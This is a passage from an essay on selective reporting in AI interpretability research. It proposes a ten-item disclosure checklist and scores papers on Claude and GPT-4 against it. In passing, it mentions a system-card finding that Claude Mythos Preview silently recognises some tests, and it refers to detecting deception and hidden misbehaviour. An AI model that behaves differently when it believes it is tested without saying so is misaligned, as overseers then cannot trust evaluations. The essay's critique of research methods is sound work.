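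*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested an intervention that did improve reporting. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked manuscripts against eight of its core items and sent the authors a list of exactly what was missing. Their revised papers adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 for papers that had only the usual review. The check took about 87 minutes per manuscript.

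The experiment had only 24 manuscripts, all at one journal. Six were rejected, and the researchers filled in their scores with a formula that gave the highest marks to the manuscripts that had started out worst, because they counted rejecting a badly reported trial as a success for the journal. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the result makes sense. These authors got specific requests from a journal that hadn't yet accepted their papers, whereas the *PLOS ONE* authors got a form that nobody was going to check.

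### Standards for machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required a checklist with each submission since 2021. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. One guideline is unusually relevant to selective reporting. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the experiments in the paper, for instance on failed experiments they left out. If a team discloses that it used ten times as much computing as its published experiments needed, readers at least know that it did a lot of other work.

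REFORMS, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. Many of the questions concern leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. A form of leakage also occurs in interpretability when researchers use the same prompts to find a latent and to show that it is specific.

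STREAM (2025) is the closest fit for closed models because it is meant for reports that developers write about their own models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, developers should give an example question, identify the version of the model they tested, and report how well people do on the same test. They could do the same for an audit of a model's internals. But STREAM is voluntary, and the medical experiments give little reason to expect a voluntary checklist to have much effect when nobody verifies compliance.

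### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for interpretability research rather than a finished checklist. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time, and the community would debate draft guidelines and revise them as evidence comes in. To motivate this, they cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third paper later showed that both were partly right.

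Lan and colleagues also illustrate an audit with an imaginary study, in which researchers claim to have found the components that make a medical model label a patient's symptoms "urgent". Auditors reproduce the main result, then notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". A component might raise this probability from 30% to 45% but also raise the probability of "non-urgent" from 30% to 45%, taking both gains from irrelevant words. It would look important by the researchers' measure, but it wouldn't help the model choose between the two labels. When the auditors recompute the results using the gap between the labels, several components have little effect or the opposite effect. Someone reading a paper about Claude could spot the questionable measure, but only Anthropic could recompute the results.

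Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to count as one consideration among many. A tool in their appendix illustrates the risk. It uses a language model to read a written explanation of a circuit and mark whether there is evidence for each of ten requirements. A toy example passes eight, including "not cherry-picked", and fails two, including repeating the analysis with different random seeds. Because the language model is given only the text, researchers who wrote that they had tested the circuit on fresh data would probably pass that requirement even if they hadn't done the test.

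They leave enforcement and the cost of verifying claims about the largest models as open problems. The platform also needs users, and they acknowledge that it doesn't have them yet.

### Five dimensions and a protocol

Barez and colleagues are more specific about what to measure. Their framework has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
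| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers disable them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

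The protocol has five steps. Researchers define the behaviour and what would count as success, choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons, apply the method with different seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report all five along with the failures. They may not report only the favourable measures.

Necessity shows how such a measure works. If *M* is the model's performance on the behaviour, then

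$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{parts disabled}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, but only 20% after researchers disable a group of latents, the group's necessity is 0.75. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to run the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen parts. If disabling random latents cuts performance to 60%, their necessity is 0.25, so a third of the original 0.75 would have come from damage that disabling any group of latents might cause.

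The measure of causal specificity is easier to manipulate. It divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an intervention changes the target by 0.6 and each control by 0.1, specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, with two controls, but 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, with ten. A developer could therefore improve its score by testing fewer side effects, so readers need to know how many controls there were and who chose them.

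Barez and colleagues concede that their measures aren't uniquely correct and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. Running the whole protocol could also be too expensive for the largest models, human studies are slow, and a method can do well on one task and badly on another. The more important gap for selective reporting is that, although the first step resembles registration, the protocol doesn't require a dated public copy of the plan or a count of the behaviours that researchers tried and abandoned beforehand. A team could explore thirty behaviours, choose the one that worked best and then follow all five steps without mentioning the other twenty-nine. The numbered list of causal assumptions that Lin and Liu propose wouldn't reveal them either.

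### When the developer is also the publisher

A journal can refuse to publish a paper until its authors supply the missing information. Nobody has that power over a developer that posts papers on its own website, so remedies that depend on it lose most of their effect.

Anyone can file a time-stamped plan in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, without going through a journal. But cheating is easier than in clinical trials, which take months and leave records at hospitals. A developer can run a steering experiment in minutes on its own computers, and no outsider would know if it registered the plan afterwards. Registration would still reveal unintentional changes to the plan, such as when a team gradually forgets that it originally planned to use a different measure.

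Preregistration can stop a developer from hand-picking a supposedly random sample of latents. The developer registers a hash of the dictionary and a rule for turning a number into a list of latents. It then applies the rule to a number that didn't exist when it filed the plan, such as the result of the following week's national lottery. Anyone can work out which latents the rule selects and check whether the paper reports all of them. The developer could still grade the labels too generously.

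An expert check would also carry over to interpretability, if the developer pays for one. At *BMJ Open*'s rate, checking a paper against 20 items would take about four hours, a trivial expense compared with training a dictionary. The checker would need the right to publish a list of unanswered requests, because otherwise the developer could ignore them without consequence.

The promise behind registered reports, to publish whatever the study finds, is harder to reproduce with developers. A developer can make that promise and still quietly drop the project if the result is embarrassing. If the plan is public, others can at least notice that the paper is missing.

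Outsiders could also score developers' interpretability papers the way Goldacre and colleagues checked trials, without permission or access to the weights. Those checks took between one and seven hours per trial, and when journals rejected the team's letters, the team posted everything on its own website. Until developers register plans, however, an auditor could list the numbers missing from a paper but couldn't tell which results the developer had dropped.

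## A minimum disclosure checklist, and how published papers measure up

The checklist below proposes ten items that a paper should disclose, based on the measurements discussed so far. No conference or company has adopted them, and some details, such as asking for 100 latents instead of 50, are judgement calls. The numbers in the third column are invented.

| Item | What to report | How it might read | Claims that need it |
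|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection rule and denominator | How the team found each latent or prompt it shows, and how many it looked at | "The most active latent on the last token of 20 prompts we wrote beforehand. All 20 are shown." | All |
| 2. Reconstruction error with L0 | Normalised error and L0 for each dictionary, and the text used | "Error 24%, L0 180, on public web text and chats" | Coverage; absence, if the search used a dictionary |
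| 3. Downstream loss with its baseline | The model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction, as a share of training compute or as loss recovered against a named baseline | "Equivalent to 8% of training compute" | Coverage; absence, if the search used a dictionary |
| 4. Dead share | Share of latents inactive on a sample, and the size of the sample | "31% inactive on 10 million tokens" | Prevalence; any claim that cites the dictionary's size |
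| 5. Scores for random latents | Each score and activation frequency, for at least 100 live latents | "118 of 200 scored above 0.7. The full list is attached." | Prevalence |
| 6. Null baseline | The same score where there is nothing to find | "60 of 200 with a frozen encoder" | Prevalence; existence, if it rests on a score |
| 7. Failure rate on a fixed set | Successes and failures on prompts chosen beforehand, or on planted problems | "We traced 27 of 100 prompts." | How often a method works; absence |
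| 8. Intervention results | How many the team tried, at what strengths, how many worked, what else changed, and what random latents did | "Of 40 latents at five strengths, 22 worked and 9 made the text incoherent. Of 40 random latents, 1 worked." | Causation |
| 9. Comparison with a simpler method | Results for both methods on cases chosen before running either | "Steering worked in 22 of 40 cases, a one-line prompt in 37." | Usefulness |
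| 10. Omissions with reasons | Each missing item, marked "withheld" or "not measured" | "Item 3 withheld, because the raw loss would reveal our training compute" | All |

The third column is nearly everything a team would have to print, and it fits on half a page.

The exact form matters because nobody can build on a number without knowing what it measures. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported how few neurons one open model needs at once. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network that the model had selected for each token, set the other neurons in those parts to zero, and found that the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share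 fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, although the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If Tigges and colleagues had reported only that neurons are sparse, inneratom-ai would have had no loss figure to hold fixed across models.

The same example shows why item 3 asks for a share of compute. A rise of 2.9% in loss sounds negligible. If loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier worked example, it is equivalent to

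$$1.029^{-20} \approx 56\%$$

of the original compute, so the model has lost the benefit of almost half of its training.

### Scores for four disclosures

The table scores three sets of papers on closed models and one finding from 2026, the claim in Anthropic's system card that Claude Mythos Preview recognises some tests without saying so. The two Claude 3.5 Haiku papers share a column because one contains the methods for the other. "Yes" means that the source gives the quantity in a usable form for the model in question. "Partly" means that it gives results without counts, bounds instead of values, or figures for a smaller stand-in model. "No" means that the number isn't where the results would lead a reader to look for it. These papers are very long and partly interactive, so a developer might show that a "no" is wrong by pointing to a chart.

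| Item | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Mythos Preview, test recognition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection and denominator | Partly: sections 2.1.1 and 5 | Partly: feature viewer | Partly: case-study paper | Partly: description of the audits |
| 2. Error with L0 | Partly: section 1.2 | Yes: charts of error | Yes: methods paper, transcoder evaluation | N/a |
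| 3. Downstream loss | No | Yes: main text and a footnote | Partly: methods paper, replacement model | N/a |
| 4. Dead share | Yes: section 1.2 | Yes: main text | No | N/a |
| 5. Random latents | Partly: section 2.3 | No | Partly: methods paper, transcoder evaluation | N/a |
| 6. Null baseline | No | No | No | Partly: coding sessions |
| 7. Failure rate | Partly: sections 3.2 and 4.2 | N/a | Partly: case-study paper | No |
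| 8. Interventions | Partly: sections 2 and 6, and an appendix | Partly: GPT-2 small only | Partly: both papers | Partly: steering results |
| 9. Simpler method | Partly: section 6.7 and an appendix | Partly: GPT-2 small only | Partly: methods paper, evaluations | Partly: comparison with a probe |
| 10. Omissions | Partly: section 1.2 | No | Partly: methods paper, evaluations | No |

None of the four papers meets the whole list. Of the 35 marks that apply, 5 are "yes", 21 are "partly" and 9 are "no". These totals are a poor basis for ranking the papers, because the items matter to different claims and a "partly" can mean anything from one missing decimal to a missing experiment. All five "yes" marks are for items 2 to 4, which describe the dictionary as a whole and can be computed from activations a team already has. No paper gets a "yes" for any item that requires counting what the researchers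 tried.

The table leaves out Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes because readers can load the models and check the claims themselves. The main example in the Anthropic paper is a Llama model with public weights, and Google DeepMind ran its comparison on Gemma.

OpenAI's 2025 study of persona latents in GPT-4o does well on item 1, where most papers are weak, because it states its filter and shows steering results for all ten latents it kept. These are the right results to report because the study supports a causal claim about those ten. It doesn't show whether the other latents in the dictionary mean anything, but the claim doesn't depend on that.

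### Marks that somebody could dispute

The Sonnet paper scores "partly" on item 1. One experiment, which selects latents by a stated rule, arguably earns a "yes", but the paper doesn't apply such a rule to most of the latents it names. In that experiment, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that are active when a user asks Sonnet about itself. They used four prompts, such as "How do you feel?", removed any latent that also responded to a question about the weather, and listed the twelve most active of those left. Readers remember the latent for ghosts and souls and the one for people who say they are fine when they may not be. But the list also includes latents for quotation marks, for words like "not" and "never", and for employees doing their jobs, so readers can see that "Sonnet thinks of itself as a ghost" would be a poor summary.

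The Sonnet paper partly meets item 7 because it reports a miss rate of about 40% for the London boroughs but gives no comparable count for its attribution experiments.

Sonnet gets a "no" on item 6 because section 2.3 compares random latents with random neurons, which aren't a null baseline, since they were trained to do something. If recent work is right that neurons are quite interpretable, the comparison is a hard test, but it still doesn't show what score Opus would give to a dictionary that had learned nothing. OpenAI's test on random noise doesn't count either, because it measured only reconstruction error.

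The Mythos Preview card is the only one of the four with any null baseline for its main measurement. That baseline is the false-alarm rate in Anthropic's own coding sessions, which were calmer than the audits, so the card does not get a "yes" on this item.

The Haiku papers get a "partly" on item 3. Their figure of 50% for matching outputs comes from a small research model, which some people would count as a "no", but Ameisen and colleagues describe the test completely, including the rule for choosing tokens, so anyone at Anthropic could repeat it on Haiku. On item 9 they come closer to a "yes" than any other paper here, because they compare cross-layer transcoders with ordinary transcoders and plain neurons on every measure of quality. They don't compare them with a method that needs no replacement model, such as a probe for the intermediate step.

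On item 10, the methods paper does something other teams could copy by explaining why it omits a measurement. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "intentionally do not measure" how much of the model's behaviour a simplified diagram explains by itself, because the diagrams leave out necessary but boring parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem". A reader may disagree with this reason. The paper gives no reason for leaving out the dead share.

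### How close "partly" is to "yes"

Many of the 21 partial marks need only one more reported count to become full marks. The team behind the Haiku case studies knows, or once knew, roughly how many prompts it tried. Anthropic must have the number of turns it graded for Mythos Preview, because it divided by that number. The hundred interpretability scores behind the Sonnet histogram presumably still exist.

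Item 8 shows how good the reporting can be without a count. To find out how Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6. Haiku answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if it had added the other number to itself. They then suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9. By the same logic, Haiku should have answered 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. They report both results, where many authors would have reported only the first, and tell readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

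They also measured interventions in bulk. Across pairs of latents, the influence a graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, errors in the size of the effects could become catastrophic over many layers, and were worse for larger dictionaries. A developer might be tempted to leave out this last result, because it means a larger dictionary can make one aspect of the explanation less faithful. They would need only a tally for the case studies themselves to get a "yes".

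The same paper reports one small experiment in full. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none. The number of prompts and the result fit in one sentence, and readers can learn a good deal from them about how far to trust a label that begins with "say".

Missing details can also make two papers from the same company hard to reconcile. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues rejected the tanh sparsity penalty because it reduced interpretability, despite its better proxy scores. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, used a tanh penalty to train Haiku's transcoder. They say they chose it because, combined with a different activation function, it did modestly better than the alternatives on reconstruction error and L0, which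 are both proxy measures. The new combination may well have fixed the old problem, and the transcoders did beat plain neurons on automated interpretability scores. But the first paper doesn't quantify the drop in interpretability, so readers can't check whether the new combination reversed it.

### Where other teams have met the hard items

Researchers have already met each item that these four disclosures miss, although mostly on open models. Korznikov and colleagues ran the frozen-encoder baseline, and the contents list of Tigges and colleagues' paper includes a set of random-direction baselines. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions in advance and said what went wrong with the three that failed. Birardi and Paulo reported success rates for 2,762 interventions alongside the rates for random latents.

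Shone and Dunlap (2026) set the best example for item 9 by including an unflattering comparison in their abstract. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. They report in the abstract that neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. There may still be reasons to use the neurons, since they need no training, and readers can weigh that against the weaker performance.

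Among experiments on closed models, the steering experiment in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card comes closest to fully satisfying item 8. Anthropic had to finish that document in time for a product launch, so a research paper should be able to report as much.

### The newest papers on closed models

Half of the checklist was designed for dictionaries, which Anthropic's newest work relies on less. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the team's publication feed, lists three papers from 2026 with findings about Claude. The table shows what a reader should look for in each.

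| Paper | Finding | Items that matter most | What they become here |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts, and these causally influence its outputs | 1, 8, 9 | How many emotions the team tried, including those with no effect; what random directions of equal length did; whether a prompt that names the emotion does the same |
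| *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May) | Claude can learn to translate its internal state into words | 2, 6, 7 | How well the words allow someone to rebuild the activations; what the method writes when given activations from unrelated text; how often it mentions a fact that researchers planted |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July) | Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing | 1, 3, 8 | How small the set is; how much worse the model gets without it, and without an equally large random set |

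*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) investigates why language models sometimes appear to have emotional reactions. Steering can support the causal claim that representations of emotion concepts influence the output. That claim can easily grow into the stronger claim that these representations are why the model reacts emotionally. Like a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, the stronger claim would need an experiment that removes the representations during ordinary use.

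In the July paper, "small" and "much larger" are claims about quantity, so a few striking examples can't establish them. The title also refers to "language models", but the evidence comes from one closed family, according to Elie in *J-space, open models*. Elie had an AI model run follow-up experiments on open models, testing questions such as how far ahead in the text the steering reaches and whether the structure transfers from one model to another. Elie acknowledges not being an expert and leaving nearly all the work to the AI, so readers shouldn't rely on the results. But the attempt was possible only because the original measurement was specific enough to copy.

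This shift looks set to continue. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

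Items 2 to 5, which include the only items on which developers currently score well, will therefore apply to fewer papers. An investigation into why a model attacked a real website can't draw a random sample of incidents, because there may be only one. Its denominator is the number of explanations the investigators considered. Suppose they test eight possible causes by steering, and an irrelevant cause has a 10% chance of seeming to work. If all eight are irrelevant, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A report that presents the explanation that worked without mentioning the other seven has the same fault as a paper that shows only the latents that steered well, and the consequences may be more serious.

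### The burden on exploratory work

Researchers have a serious objection to any list like this. Interpretability is a young field in which people often don't know what they're looking for until they find it. Nobody could have registered a plan to discover that Haiku picks its rhymes in advance. Anthropic's team has argued along these lines since at least March 2024, when it published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's list, qualitative aspects may be more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. A researcher who has to complete ten items may decide not to write up a curious observation. The informal monthly updates would be affected first, and because many of Anthropic's negative results appear there, the checklist could end up hiding the failures it was meant to reveal.

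The objection is right about a checklist that applies in full to every claim, but it's much weaker if the required items depend on the claim. The times below are guesses for a team that already has its dictionary and tools.

| Claim | Items | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| "We found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge." | 1, 10 | Under an hour |
| "This latent makes the model talk about the bridge." | 1, 8, 10 | A day or two |
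| "Most latents are interpretable." | 1, 4, 5, 6, 10 | Several days and one small extra dictionary |
| "The dictionary captures most of the computation." | 1, 2, 3, 10 | A day |
| "Steering is a good way to control the model." | 1, 8, 9, 10 | A week |
| "We found no sign of deception." | 1, 7, 10, and 2 and 3 if the search used a dictionary | Weeks, mostly spent planting problems |

An exploratory paper mostly makes claims of the first kind, so it would only have to say how the team found its examples and what it left out. A note in an informal update could cover both in two sentences.

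A team that finds the disclosure burden too heavy can weaken its claim. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" needs two items if the team inserts "some" and five if it inserts "most". The strongest version of the claim has to determine how many items are required, wherever it appears, including in the blog post and the system card. Otherwise a developer could make a modest claim in the paper and a stronger one in the press release.

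Item 7 also applies to sentences that hardly look like findings. Near the end of the Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues name two ways their methods could mislead them: imperfect dictionaries might create illusions, and latents might have effects that don't match the text that activates them. They add that they "have not seen evidence of either". That is a claim of absence, so they would have to say how they looked or cut the sentence, and the paper would lose very little without it.

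Software can count what researchers try while exploring, which removes the usual excuse for missing denominators, that nobody keeps a tally. Researchers at these companies open latents in an internal browser and run steering experiments with commands, and software can log both. The count would be crude, since it would include accidental clicks and repeated runs. But reporting that "our tools recorded 640 latents opened and 210 steering runs for this paper" would rule out most of the worst possibilities, and would take no effort after the first day.

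Computing costs are a better excuse for skipping the null baseline, but still a weak one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that's about $630. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 5 million latents, they estimate 3,844 hours, or about $11,500. Training would cost more for a model like Sonnet, but the null dictionary can be small. According to Templeton and colleagues, the compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Their smallest dictionary had one thirty-second as many latents as their largest. Training a frozen-encoder version of the smallest would therefore have taken about 3% as much compute as training the largest, or less with fewer steps.

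Item 10 should also take little effort, because the company has often made the decision already. Olah, a co-author of the Sonnet and Haiku papers, has written that Anthropic considers every release case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, with a formal review for difficult cases. If the company decided to withhold something, it can say so without revealing how valuable the material would be to a rival.

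Scaling the items to each claim doesn't account for the impression that many examples create together. A paper with ninety named latents makes only ninety modest existence claims, but anyone who reads through ninety good latents will come away believing that most latents are good, even if the paper never says so. A sensible rule would be to add a random sample once a paper shows more than about ten examples. It would take an afternoon to draw twenty latents with a random number generator and print them in the same format as the chosen ones, without trying to explain the strange ones. Readers could then see whether 15 of the 20 made sense or only 4, and judge whether their impression was justified.
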